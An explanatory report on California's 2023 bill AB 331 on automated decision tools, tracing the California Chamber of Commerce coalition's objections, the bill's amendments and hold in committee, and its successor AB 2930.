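# The California Chamber of Commerce's opposition to AB 331, the 2023 bill on automated decision tools

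## What AB 331 would have required

AB 331 was a 2023 California bill on artificial intelligence tools that decide, or largely decide, matters such as who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical care. It would have required businesses and public agencies that build or use them to assess the tools every year for discriminatory effects, and it would have prohibited the use of tools that discriminate. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business associations against the bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held it in May 2023, and it died without a floor vote.

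CalChamber is a statewide business association that lobbies in Sacramento. By the bill's first hearing, on April 11, 2023, its coalition had nineteen trade associations, according to *AB 331* (2023), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for that hearing. They ranged from bankers, grocers and retailers to the technology groups TechNet and NetChoice. In their letter, CalChamber's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023), they objected to the bill's private lawsuits and fines, its overlap with other pending rules, its breadth, and its assessment and notice duties.

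Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda who later became chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote the bill. The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2025) counts her among the first lawmakers in the country to try to write the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights into state law. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published that document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022. It was non-binding guidance, as the National Law Review noted at the time, so its principles had force only where a legislature or agency adopted them.

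The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems. AB 331 addressed all of them except data privacy, which earlier California legislation had already covered at length. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination closely follows the White House wording. The bill was otherwise narrower and less strict. It applied only to AI built or adapted for certain decisions, while the Blueprint applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The Blueprint also calls for independent evaluation, with the results made public whenever possible, whereas AB 331 let companies evaluate themselves and send the results to a state agency.

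AB 13, a similar 2021 bill by Assemblymember Ed Chau, dealt with high-risk automated systems that state agencies buy. It would have required contractors to submit an impact assessment with their bids and agencies to report how they planned to use the system. According to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331*, opponents complained that the assessments were too broad and would slow purchasing, and the Legislature eventually gutted the bill and reused it for an unrelated subject. AB 331 went much further because it covered private business as well as government.

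A California bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which review its substance. In the Assembly, AB 331 went to Privacy and Consumer Protection and then to Judiciary, and each passed it 8 to 3, according to the action history in Plural Policy's *AB 331*. Bills that cost the state money go next to an appropriations committee. Under the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *2025-26 Committee Rules*, a bill with a fiscal effect of $150,000 or more in any year generally goes onto the suspense file, a list of bills that the committee later votes on at a hearing without testimony. These hearings take place in May and August. In the summer of 2024, the appropriations committees stopped about a third of the 830 bills on the list, CalMatters (2025) reported. Unless the committee holds a bill, it goes to the floor for a vote by the full chamber, then through the same stages in the other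 house, and finally to the governor. A bill's author can delay a floor vote by moving the bill to the inactive file and, as the California Globe explains, can bring it back later with a day's published notice.

### Tools and decisions in scope

Bauer-Kahan accepted a set of technical amendments at the April 11 hearing, and LegiScan's *Automated decision tools* (2023) has the text that resulted. Everything in it depends on the term "automated decision tool" (ADT), which has three parts:

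- The system or service uses artificial intelligence, meaning a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people define.
- Someone has "specifically developed and marketed" it, or specifically modified it, for the purpose in question.
- That purpose is to make consequential decisions, or to be a controlling factor in making them.

The requirement of a specific purpose excludes much ordinary software. If a manager asked a general chatbot whom to promote, the chatbot would not be an ADT if nobody had built, sold or altered it for promotions. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought a program that schedules fast-food workers' shifts probably would be one, because allocating tasks is an employment decision under the bill. As an example of a modified tool, the bill's author described a system for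 predicting whether someone will reoffend that an agency then adapts to decide who gets reentry services.

"Controlling factor" is harder to apply, because the bill didn't define it. Committee staff took it to mean that the tool's output ultimately determines the decision, so that a significantly different output would have led to a different decision. Under that reading, a system that produces credit scores is an ADT if the score can outweigh everything else in a mortgage application. The staff thought the lack of a definition gave the law useful flexibility. In 2024, similar wording appeared in several states' bills and in a model bill from Workday, a human-resources software company. Worker advocates told The Record, for its article *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, that an employer could escape regulation by denying that its tool was the controlling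 factor, and that nobody could easily prove otherwise without independent audits. AB 331 had the same weakness, though the advocates were not discussing that bill.

The bill defined a "consequential decision" as one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's life in any of eleven areas: employment (including pay, hiring, firing and the automated allocation of tasks), education, housing, essential utilities, family planning, health care, financial services, criminal justice, legal services, voting, and "access to benefits or services or assignment of penalties." Utilities included internet access and transportation, education included software that detects cheating, and the last area was not limited to a particular field.

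The bill defined "algorithmic discrimination" as an ADT contributing to unjustified differential treatment of people, or to unjustified impacts that disfavor them, because of race, sex, age, religion, disability or another characteristic that state law protects. The bill's list included limited English proficiency and reproductive health, which the Blueprint's list did not. Because the definition covered impacts as well as treatment, a tool could meet it even if no one intended to discriminate.

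### Duties of developers and deployers

The bill divided responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer designs, codes or produces an automated decision tool, or substantially modifies an AI system to create one. A deployer uses the tool to make decisions about people. A state or local agency could be either, and a company that built a tool for its own use would be both.

AB 331 would have required developers and deployers each to complete an impact assessment, a written evaluation of the tool, by January 1, 2025, and every year after, plus another as soon as feasible after any significant update. Both assessments had to cover the tool's purpose, its outputs, the kind of personal data it processes, its potential adverse impacts on protected groups, and how people would use or monitor it. The developer also had to describe what it had done to reduce known risks of discrimination.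 The deployer had to describe its safeguards, explain how it had checked or would check the tool's validity or relevance, and state whether its use matched what the developer intended.

The deployer needed information from the developer to make that comparison, so the bill required developers to provide a statement of the tool's intended uses and documentation of its known limitations, the type of data used to train it, and how they had evaluated it before sale. Developers could withhold trade secrets.

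Under AB 331, if a hospital bought a program that ranks job applicants, the vendor would have to assess the program across its expected uses, and the hospital would have to assess its effect on the hospital's own applicants, who might differ greatly from the people in the vendor's tests. The hospital would also have to tell each applicant, before or when it used the program, that an automated decision tool was making or controlling the decision. The notice would have to include the tool's purpose, a contact, and a plain-language description that covered any human role in the process.

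An applicant could refuse the tool and ask for another selection process only if the hospital based its decision solely on the tool's output and an alternative was "technically feasible." If the tool was the controlling factor but a recruiter had some discretion over the result, the bill would still have required the notice and the assessments, but the applicant could not have opted out.

AB 331 would also have required developers and deployers to maintain a governance program of safeguards against reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The safeguards would have to suit the organization's size and resources and the cost of the available methods. At least one employee would run the program, with authority to tell the employer that a tool broke the law, and the employer would then have to investigate promptly. The program would include a yearly review, and the organization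 would have to keep its assessments for two years. It would also have to publish a policy summarizing the types of ADTs it used or supplied and how it managed the risks.

The bill's one outright prohibition would have barred deployers from using an ADT in a way that contributed to algorithmic discrimination. The preemption clause, which appears in the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 331* (2023), would have kept cities and counties from adopting or enforcing their own rules on impact assessments or governance programs for ADTs. It did not cover local rules on other aspects of automated decisions.

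Deployers with fewer than 25 employees would have been exempt from the impact assessment and the governance program, and so would have had no assessment to file with the state. A ten-person property manager who screened tenants with an ADT would still have had to notify applicants, honor opt-outs, publish a policy and obey the ban on discrimination. The exemption would not have covered small developers, or deployers that, as of the end of the previous calendar year, had used an ADT that affected more than 999 people per year.

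### Enforcement

Developers and deployers would have had 60 days after completing an impact assessment to send it to the Civil Rights Department, the state agency that enforces California's employment discrimination law. The department could have sought an administrative fine of up to $10,000 per violation from those who failed to do so, and each day of using a tool without a submitted assessment would have been a separate violation.

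If the hospital finishes its assessment of the hiring program on January 1, 2025, the filing is due by March 2. If the hospital forgets to file and its recruiters use the program every day from March 3 through April 1, it commits 30 violations, one for each day. At $10,000 per violation, the maximum fine is $300,000, though the department could ask for less. Only days of actual use count, so if the recruiters used the program on 20 of those days, the maximum would be $200,000.

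The law firm WilmerHale, in *California Proposes Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), read the bill as letting the department seek these fines from anyone who failed to submit an assessment, but apparently not from anyone who submitted a poor one. The department could, however, share assessments with other state entities, which WilmerHale thought might include the Attorney General.

From January 1, 2026, AB 331 would have let people sue a developer or deployer for violating any part of the bill, whether the violation was a missing notice or a discriminatory result. A plaintiff who won could have received compensatory damages, a declaration of rights, an injunction (a court order to stop or change a practice), and attorney's fees and costs.

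The bill gave businesses 45 days to cure a violation and avoid an injunction. A plaintiff seeking an injunction first had to give the business written notice of the violation. The claim for an injunction ended if, within 45 days, the business showed the court that it had fixed the problem and stated in writing that no further violations would occur. A cure did not affect claims for damages or the Civil Rights Department's fines, and a business could not use the provision again for substantially the same violation.

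### The supporters' case

Four organizations registered support before the first hearing: the NAACP's state conference for California and Hawaii, the digital-rights group Oakland Privacy, the Santa Monica Democratic Club and the Israeli-American Civic Action Network. Committee staff also favored the bill, calling it sound policy to make developers and deployers examine their own systems, since they know the most about them. Staff wanted the public to be better informed about automated decision tools, and developers and deployers to think more carefully about the tools' effects, before the technology became too widespread to control.

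The staff's most striking example was a Michigan state software system that ran with minimal employee oversight and wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Many of them paid heavy fines, went bankrupt or lost their homes, and fewer than 8% of the charges held up on appeal. The case strongly supports checking whether a tool works, which AB 331's assessments would have required of an agency like Michigan's. It is weaker support for the ban, because the staff's account does not suggest that the errors fell on any protected group. Another of the staff's examples, a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, has little to do with the bill, because braking for a pedestrian is not a decision in any of the eleven areas.

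The NAACP's example fits AB 331 much better. A study in *Science* found that an algorithm for allocating hospital care used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less spent on them, so the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients, and they missed out on care. The kind of analysis of adverse impacts by race that AB 331 would have required is a direct way to look for this sort of error. At the hearing, the NAACP's Taneicia Herring also cited an experimental Amazon hiring algorithm that disproportionately rejected women, and a program that scored criminal defendants' risk in ways judges could not fully understand (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2023).

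Bauer-Kahan told the committee that half of companies were already using ADTs to make consequential decisions. The committee's analysis does not support that claim. It cites a McKinsey survey in which 50% of responding organizations used AI, with no indication of what they used it for.

Assemblymember Bill Essayli asked why the state needed AB 331 when discrimination was already illegal, whether by a person or an algorithm. Bauer-Kahan replied that a civil rights claim depends on a serious disparity and on people knowing that something has happened to them, whereas an assessment could catch the problem before the tool did harm. She expected most tools to be discriminatory in their first form, and expected companies to find and fix the bias during the assessment. She argued that, done well, this could make hiring less biased than when people made the decisions alone. Essayli accepted the aim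 but thought that Amazon could have been sued under existing law, and he worried about the bill's new private right of action.

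## The coalition's case against the bill in April 2023

On April 4, 2023, a week before AB 331's first hearing, CalChamber policy advocate Ronak Daylami sent the Assembly's privacy committee a letter on behalf of CalChamber and 17 other organizations. Five represented banks, credit unions, card companies and other lenders. Four were technology groups, and four represented grocers, retailers, food producers and manufacturers. The remaining four were associations for payroll processors and market researchers, a coalition on privacy and security policy, and the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that works on liability law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023) lists 19 opponents, these 18 and the California Apartment Association, which wrote its own letter. The California Association of Realtors opposed the bill unless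 it was amended.

The coalition shared the bill's aim of reducing bias in consequential decisions, which CalChamber called "not only laudable, but critical." At the hearing, Daylami said businesses largely agreed with Bauer-Kahan in principle. But the coalition argued that people discriminate too, and that automated tools might reduce human bias or even eliminate it one day, so a law that discouraged their use could leave more discrimination in place. Bauer-Kahan also thought the tools could make decisions fairer, provided that companies tested and corrected them. The coalition feared that the testing requirement, enforced through lawsuits and fines, would deter companies from using the tools at all.

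Neither side had much evidence about how companies would respond. Bauer-Kahan told the committee that many companies already did impact assessments and were helping with the bill, but she didn't name any. The coalition didn't estimate what an assessment would cost. Its examples of useful tools included ones that speed up credit approvals, detect fraud, and enter the same data in two places. AB 331 could have covered a tool that approves credit, but not a data-entry tool, because data entry doesn't involve making decisions about people.

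### Lawsuits, fines and the right to cure

The coalition's first objection was to the private right of action, which let people sue over a violation of any part of the bill. It pointed to the California Consumer Privacy Act, a 2018 data privacy law that voters expanded in 2020 through Proposition 24. It wrote that companies were still working toward full compliance with that law, and that the state's privacy agency had made this harder by issuing regulations late. The Legislature and the voters had left most enforcement of the law to the agency and the Attorney General, and the coalition urged the same restraint for AB 331. It did not mention that AB 331 already delayed private suits until January 2026, a year after the first assessments were due.

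The coalition also complained that the bill did not make clear what counted as one violation. If a company mistakenly left a possible harm out of an assessment, the state might count one violation, or one for every person the tool affected. The hospital that forgot to file faced a maximum fine of $300,000 for 30 days of use. But if it had screened 5,000 applicants in that time, a fine of $10,000 per applicant would come to $50 million.

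The bill already specified how to count violations when setting fines. The March 30 text, which appears in CalMatters' bill history, counted them by the day, regardless of how many people the tool affected, and applied fines only to failure to submit an assessment. Bauer-Kahan had added the daily count five days before the coalition sent its letter, which may explain why the coalition overlooked it.

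The objection was sound as it applied to lawsuits. The bill did not specify whether someone could sue over an honest omission from an assessment, and staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that Bauer-Kahan define a violation more fully. The bill set no fixed sum per violation in these suits, so plaintiffs would have had to prove a loss to collect damages. But a business that lost in court could also have had to pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

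The coalition contrasted the bill's maximum fine of $10,000 with the privacy law's $2,500, or $7,500 for intentional violations. It also said the state would not have to show actual harm to anyone. Both points are accurate. But a failure to file paperwork rarely has an identifiable victim, and staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill on April 18, thought the assessments were arguably important enough to justify high penalties.

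The coalition supported a right to cure but called AB 331's version "inadequate and illusory." It objected that a cure could prevent an injunction but not damages or fines. It also objected to the required statement that no further violations would occur, which it read as a promise never to break the law again. It argued that no company could realistically make that promise about a complicated and changing technology. The bill did not say whether the statement covered every violation or only a repeat of the same one, so a cautious lawyer would probably have read it as the coalition did.

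Some committee members had similar concerns. According to the CalMatters hearing transcript, Assemblymember Joe Patterson thought it was too early to impose this liability on such a new technology. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who had run a company with 40 million monthly online users, strongly supported the bill but hoped companies would get a chance to correct themselves after a warning. Bauer-Kahan acknowledged that the opponents wanted a broader right to cure and said talks were continuing.

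A week later, the Assembly Judiciary Committee staff went much of the way toward the coalition's position on lawsuits. They called the right to sue over any violation "arguably unduly expansive, and impractical." An ordinary person would have no way of knowing that a company had failed to file an assessment, they reasoned, and might never have any contact with that company. Bauer-Kahan accepted the point, and her April 19 amendments changed who could sue:

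- Individuals could sue only deployers, and only if they proved that a tool's use had resulted in algorithmic discrimination that actually harmed them.
- The Attorney General and local public attorneys could sue developers or deployers over any violation, but could not collect damages.

The right to cure now applied to public attorneys' requests for injunctions. The amendments kept the promise that the coalition had objected to and required businesses to make it under penalty of perjury. CalChamber still opposed the bill at the April 18 hearing.

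The staff defended the remaining private suits with an example of two job applicants whose résumés are nearly identical, except that one has a Latino name. If an employer rejects that applicant because of the name, the applicant may have a claim under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's employment and housing discrimination law. If an online portal rejects the applicant instead, the employer might try to blame the software, and AB 331 would close that loophole.

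The staff admitted that existing law arguably covered both cases. CalChamber has since taken that view firmly, writing in *Automated Decision-Making Tools*, a February 2025 account of why it opposed AB 331 and its successor, that state discrimination laws apply whatever technology a business uses. If CalChamber is right, employers cannot avoid liability by using software, so the loophole does not exist. But then the narrower private right would also have added little to the liability businesses already faced.

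Later in 2023, after the bill had stalled, Capitol Weekly interviewed people on both sides about whether individuals should be able to sue under it. Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association liked the bill's purpose and did not object to enforcement by the Attorney General, who does not sue for profit. Huff said private suits would let people make a living from litigation and would pass the cost on to consumers. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said industry often gets private suits removed from bills because it does not want individuals to have the power to pursue their rights. Without strong enforcement, Tsukayama said, a bill is "just a lot of pretty words." Bauer-Kahan said the bill needed "teeth" but the means were negotiable.

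By then the April amendments had given public attorneys sole power to sue over missing assessments, notices and governance programs. The dispute over private suits therefore concerned only people who could prove that a tool had discriminated against them and harmed them. This group is much smaller than the one the coalition had warned about in its letter, and it has the most obvious claim to a remedy.

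At the April 11 hearing, the privacy committee also considered AB 1546, which would have given the Attorney General five years instead of one to sue under the consumer privacy law. The coalition had offered that law as its model for enforcing AB 331. A state Justice Department lawyer said one year was too short to investigate complex cases. Daylami and Huff both opposed the extension. Daylami said CalChamber knew of no case that the deadline had blocked, and that quicker action would put businesses on notice sooner. The two groups' opposition to a longer deadline lends some support to Tsukayama's skepticism about public enforcement.

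### Overlap with other bills and rules

The coalition counted at least five bills, including AB 331, and two state agencies working on automated decisions or AI bias. It described only three of the other bills, and by its account none of these would have put duties on private companies. AB 302 would have had the state inventory its agencies' high-risk systems. SB 313 would have created an office to guide agencies' use of AI, and SB 721 would have created a working group to report on AI and recommend a legal definition of it. Private companies had little reason to fear a conflict with these bills, though a new definition of AI might have caused complications later.

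The overlap with the two agencies' planned rules was more serious. Proposition 24 had ordered the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on opting out of automated decisions and on explaining them to consumers. The agency had closed a preliminary comment period the week before the letter but had not published a draft. The Civil Rights Council, part of the department that would have received AB 331's assessments, had already published draft changes to its employment rules to cover automated systems. An employer that used software to rank applicants might have had to follow both sets of rules as well as AB 331, with different definitions and opt-out conditions.

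AB 331 had no clause on how its duties would fit with the agencies' rules, or on whether complying with one set of requirements would count toward complying with another. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted the concern and suggested that Bauer-Kahan clarify the boundaries. The concern justified coordinating the rules but did not prove that they would clash, because the privacy agency had not yet proposed any. LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management* reports that the agency voted in 2025 to weaken its rules under pressure from lawmakers, business groups and the governor.

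The coalition did not mention the one provision that would have reduced overlap, a ban on separate city and county rules about assessments and governance programs. Bauer-Kahan removed the ban in the April 19 amendments. The Assembly Judiciary Committee staff had found it needlessly restrictive, reasoning that cities and counties know their local businesses well and could help develop a statewide policy. Without the ban, businesses would have faced a greater risk of conflicting requirements than under the version of the bill that the coalition's letter addressed.

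### The bill's scope

The coalition thought each of the bill's eleven areas, such as housing or health care, was complicated enough to deserve its own law. It objected that the bill did not define any of them narrowly. The coalition also gave two examples of how a small business might unknowingly break the law.

In one example, a business checks its appointment calendar to see whether it can offer someone a service or a job interview by a certain date. An ordinary calendar would not have been an automated decision tool under the bill. It shows which times are free, which takes no artificial intelligence, and companies develop and market calendars to keep track of appointments, not to decide who gets a job or medical care. Relying on the calendar in this way would not have made it an automated decision tool, because the definition depended on what someone had built, marketed or modified the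 product to do.

Some scheduling software would have come closer to qualifying under the bill. The privacy committee's staff thought the program for scheduling fast-food shifts would probably qualify. An AI product that clinics buy to decide which patients get the earliest appointments might also have qualified, since it would affect the availability of health care. The coalition could have made a better case with a product like that.

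In the other example, a business uses software to judge whether it is ready to expand or needs more employees. The bill covered decisions with a significant effect on "an individual's life" and required deployers to notify the person the decision was about. A forecast that a shop needs two more clerks is not about any particular person, so there would be nobody to notify unless the software also chose the clerks.

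The coalition quoted the undefined phrase "controlling factor" without objecting to it, but it did object that the bill never explained when an alternative to an automated decision was "technically feasible." Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw that second phrase as a significant limit on the right to opt out, and so as a protection for businesses. The extent of the limit was uncertain because the bill did not say whether expense mattered. A landlord with 500 applications, for example, could read every one by hand, but at great expense.

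Landlords made a similar complaint about the opt-out. The California Apartment Association wrote that owners rely on credit and eviction reports and would have no objective way to judge an applicant who opted out. It wanted the bill to exclude rental housing. The opt-out was narrower than the association suggested, because it applied only when the tool's output was the sole basis for the decision. An owner who considered a credit score along with an applicant's income and references would not have had to offer an alternative. An eviction report that only lists court records would probably not have counted as AI.

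The coalition also wrote that the bill applied to businesses of all sizes, which was only partly true. The March 30 text already exempted most deployers with fewer than 25 employees from the two most demanding duties, the impact assessment and the governance program.

The exemption did not fully answer the burden argument, because its limit of 999 people a year was low for a business that screens applicants. A ten-person rental agency that ran 20 applicants a week through an ADT would reach 1,040 in a year and lose the exemption. A clinic with 40 employees would be too large to qualify, and a two-person software startup would not qualify either, because the exemption did not cover developers. Daylami told the committee that many smaller businesses lacked both the expertise to do an assessment and the money to hire an expert, which was a reasonable concern for businesses like these.

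### Assessments and notices

The coalition objected that developers and deployers would each have to do a full assessment of the same tool. Five of the six items in the developer's assessment were also among the eight in the deployer's, in nearly the same words. A deployer could have copied some of them, such as the description of the tool's outputs, largely from the developer's documents, but it would have had to analyze adverse impacts itself.

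The coalition worried that neither deployers nor developers would know enough to do a full assessment. A deployer might not understand the technology, and a developer might not know how customers had modified the tool or what they used it for. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded to the concern about deployers. They pointed out that the bill already required developers to share documentation, and said Bauer-Kahan could consider requiring more.

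The amendments did not address the coalition's objection about developers, and the next round made the problem worse. The staff had described a change requiring developers to analyze adverse impacts from "the use" of the tool. The April 13 text instead required them to analyze impacts from "the deployer's use," which a company with hundreds of customers might know very little about. The requirement on safeguards was less demanding, since developers had to describe only what they had done about risks they knew of.

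The coalition also objected to the timing of assessments, which were due every year and again after any "significant update." The staff answered the objection to annual assessments by pointing to the small-deployer exemption. The bill defined a significant update as a new version, new release or other update that changed the tool's use case, key functionality or expected outcomes, which the coalition found ambiguous. A routine bug-fix release probably would not count, but a tool that its developer regularly retrains on new data could be a harder case, because each retraining might change the expected outcomes.

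The staff resisted the coalition's confidentiality proposals the most. The coalition wanted to exempt assessments from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request government documents, and to limit when state agencies could share them. It argued that companies would otherwise write guarded assessments for fear that plaintiffs would use them as "litigation bait." The staff replied that these limits could keep both the public and the state from responding to automated decision tools in an informed way, and left it to Bauer-Kahan to find a balance.

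The coalition could have made a stronger argument about trade secrets. It said the bill protected them, but that protection covered only the documents that developers gave deployers, not the assessments that companies would file with the state. A narrower exemption, limited to trade secrets, would have closed this gap and still let outsiders see what a company had found about discrimination. Companies would still have had a reason not to be candid, because plaintiffs could use a frank account of a tool's biases against them.

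The coalition's best-known example was a hospital emergency room that uses a tool to help decide which patients to treat first. Daylami asked the committee to imagine staff interrupting lifesaving treatment to tell a patient about the tool and offer a chance to opt out. The opt-out part of the example is weak because, if doctors and nurses could overrule the tool, its output would not have been the sole basis for the decision, and patients would have had no right to opt out.

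The objection to the notice requirement is stronger. If the tool effectively determined the order of treatment, the hospital would have had to notify each patient before or when it used the tool, and the bill made no exception for someone who arrived unconscious. It also did not say whether a sign in the waiting room would be enough for everyone else. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that Bauer-Kahan might need to clarify the duty for emergencies in which advance notice is impossible. Neither set of April amendments clarified it, and CalChamber was still using the emergency room as an example in 2025.

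## From the hold in Appropriations to AB 2930, 2023 to 2024

Bauer-Kahan amended AB 331 twice after its first hearing. The April 13 text left the provisions on lawsuits, fines and the right to cure unchanged from March 30. The April 19 text, the last version, rewrote most of the enforcement provisions, including who could sue.

The last text of the bill, the California Legislature's *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023), also removed injunctions from the remedies available to individuals, who could still collect damages and legal fees. Someone rejected by a hiring program because of race could seek compensation for the lost job, but only a public attorney could use the bill to ask a court to stop the employer from running the program.

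Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee explained that requiring actual harm would bar lawsuits by people who try a tool only to show that it discriminates. Civil rights groups have long used such testers against landlords, sending applicants who differ only in race to ask about the same apartment. Testing might be the easiest way to expose a biased program, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how the program treated anyone else. Under the amended bill, testers could take their results to a public attorney but could not sue on their own.

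Bauer-Kahan also changed the ban, which had covered using a tool in a manner that "contributes to" algorithmic discrimination, to cover only a use that "results in" it. The committee's staff had thought the old wording impractical, because it was unclear how a plaintiff would prove the manner of use or how a company would show that its tool had not contributed. But the bill still defined algorithmic discrimination as a tool contributing to unjustified treatment or impacts, so the looser test remained in the definition, and a court would have had to decide how much the amendment had changed.

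The amendments made the right to cure easier to use. A company now had only to fix the problem in time and send the public attorney the signed promise, without having to prove the fix to a court. The amendments also deleted the rule against curing substantially the same violation twice, although a company that did so would have to repeat, under penalty of perjury, a promise it had already broken. Since public attorneys could not collect damages, a cure now eliminated most of the relief they could seek. Individuals' suits for damages still had no cure period.

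Two changes went against business. The amendments removed the ban on local rules, and they dropped the January 2026 start date for suits by public attorneys, who could have sued as soon as the law took effect. Private suits still could not begin until January 2026.

The coalition got much of what it wanted on lawsuits and a little of what it wanted on curing violations. It got nothing on fines, notices, opt-outs or the confidentiality of assessments. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought the narrower right to sue might at least partly address the opponents' concern, though the staff's main reasons for it were practical.

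### The hold in May 2023

All 19 opponents on the privacy committee's list still opposed the bill at the Judiciary hearing on April 18, although the committee's analysis already set out the new limits on lawsuits. Mortgage bankers, an escrow association and three rental housing groups also spoke against the bill that day. Unease extended beyond business groups, as the California Nurses Association registered a "concern." The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, joined the four original supporters. The committee passed the bill 8 to 3, the same margin as in the privacy committee.

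The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee. According to the committee's staff analysis, the Civil Rights Department expected to need 45 to 60 permanent employees, at $17 million to $20 million a year, to take in the assessments and to impose and collect fines. Even the low end of that range is more than 110 times the $150,000 that generally sends a bill to the suspense file. The department cautioned that it had no reliable estimate of how many companies and agencies would file, which made the figure somewhat speculative. Fines might have brought in significant revenue, but the staff could not say how much.

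The signed promise in the right to cure would also add court costs, because a false one would be a crime. The staff assumed five prosecutions a year, each taking two days of court time at $8,000 a day. The total of $80,000 was trivial compared with the department's estimate.

The committee put AB 331 on the suspense file on May 17 and held it there the next day. Under the California constitution, a bill introduced in the first year of a two-year session must pass the chamber where it began by January 31 of the second year. AB 331 did not pass the Assembly in time and formally died on January 31, 2024.

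The bill's official history records that the committee held AB 331 "under submission," meaning it kept the bill without sending it to the floor. The history gives no reason for the hold, so the idea that the coalition stopped the bill is an inference.

This view has some merit. The opponents represented a large part of the state's economy, from banks to grocers, and had opposed the bill at every stage. Appropriations staff mentioned the "long list" of them in the analysis. Suspense hearings also take no testimony, which makes it easier to hold a bill that has a popular aim but influential opponents.

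But the same opponents had already failed twice to stop the bill in committee, and its cost could explain the hold even without lobbying. California faced a budget deficit that spring, and AB 331 would have required permanent new staff, though the number was uncertain. Some members may also have preferred to wait for two state agencies that were writing their own rules on automated decisions. These explanations could all be true, since a committee looking for savings might start with the expensive bills that had the most opponents.

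Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 2930, offers some further evidence that opposition alone did not stop AB 331. It passed the Assembly in May 2024 even though CalChamber still opposed it. AB 2930 required companies to hand over assessments only when the state asked for them, which should have meant far less work for the Civil Rights Department. But it also left out private suits, the coalition's first objection to AB 331, so it may have passed because of the lower cost, because dropping those suits weakened the opposition, or both.

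### AB 2930

Capitol Weekly's *AB 331 a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools*, published after the hold, predicted that the issue would return and that Bauer-Kahan would rethink private suits, widen the right to cure and narrow the bill's scope. Bauer-Kahan, by then chair of the privacy committee, introduced AB 2930 on February 15, 2024. It kept AB 331's basic design of assessments, notices, opt-outs and a ban on discriminatory tools.

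The privacy committee passed AB 2930 by 8 to 3 on April 16. A week later the next committee passed it 9 to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2930* (2024), a slightly better result than AB 331's at that stage. The full Assembly passed it on May 21, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2930* (2024). Bauer-Kahan and the Senate kept revising it, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) includes versions from as late as August 28. The table compares the main enforcement provisions in the last version of AB 331 and three versions of AB 2930, including the June 24 text that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on July 2.

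| | AB 331, April 19, 2023 | AB 2930 as introduced | AB 2930, June 24, 2024 | AB 2930, August 28, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | People harmed by discrimination; public attorneys | Public attorneys | Public attorneys; Civil Rights Department | Civil Rights Department only |
| When companies had to submit an assessment | Within 60 days of completing it | Within 7 days of a request | Within 30 days of a request | Within 30 days of a request |
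| Which agency received it | Civil Rights Department | Civil Rights Department | California Privacy Protection Agency | Civil Rights Department |
| Fine for not submitting it | Up to $10,000 for each day of use | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 | None |
| Civil penalty for discrimination | None, though individuals could win damages | $25,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation |
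| Public access to assessments | No exemption | State removes trade secrets first | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |

Capitol Weekly was right about private lawsuits, which Bauer-Kahan gave up from the start. By the end, people harmed by a tool could not sue under the bill and had to rely on a single department to act. In 2023 the Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested strengthening that department's powers because it would hold the assessments and know the most about possible violations. AB 2930 strengthened those powers and then removed them from everyone else.

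The forecast about the right to cure was wrong, at least on the points the coalition had complained about. In all of these versions, a cure still protected a company only against an injunction and required it to promise no further violations. The opt-out also kept its two conditions.

The coalition got the confidentiality it had asked for in 2023. The introduced bill protected only trade secrets, so the public could have read what a company had found about discrimination. By June the bill exempted the whole assessment from public records requests. The last version, in CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024), added that a company would not waive attorney-client privilege by giving an assessment to the state.

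This protection became more important because the June amendments gave the assessments greater consequences. Earlier versions banned the use of a tool that resulted in discrimination. Under the new text, a deployer whose assessment identified a "reasonable risk" of discrimination could not use the tool until it had reduced the risk, and developers faced a similar limit. Companies would have to act before a tool hurt anyone, but a careful company might have to shelve a tool while a careless one that had found no risk kept using its own. The rule also gave companies another reason to write the guarded assessments that the coalition had warned of, even with the records closed to the public.

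The June version also required that the people affected get a notice before the decision and a chance to correct wrong personal data. The last version specified the other things they would receive: a simple explanation of the main factors behind the decision, a summary of the latest impact assessment, and notices in every language that at least 1% of Californians speak. These requirements went well beyond the notices that the coalition had opposed in AB 331.

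### New supporters and old opponents

Microsoft and Workday supported AB 2930, while CalChamber remained opposed. Both companies could expect to be developers under such a law. Many members of CalChamber's coalition represented businesses more likely to be deployers, such as lenders, grocers and retailers. A software company that already tests its products might see some benefit in a law that makes competitors do the same, whereas a grocer would mainly see a new duty. This may help explain why the two companies disagreed with CalChamber.

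Labor and civil society groups wanted a stronger bill, and they had reason to, since companies would still assess their own tools, the public could not see the results, and individuals could not sue.

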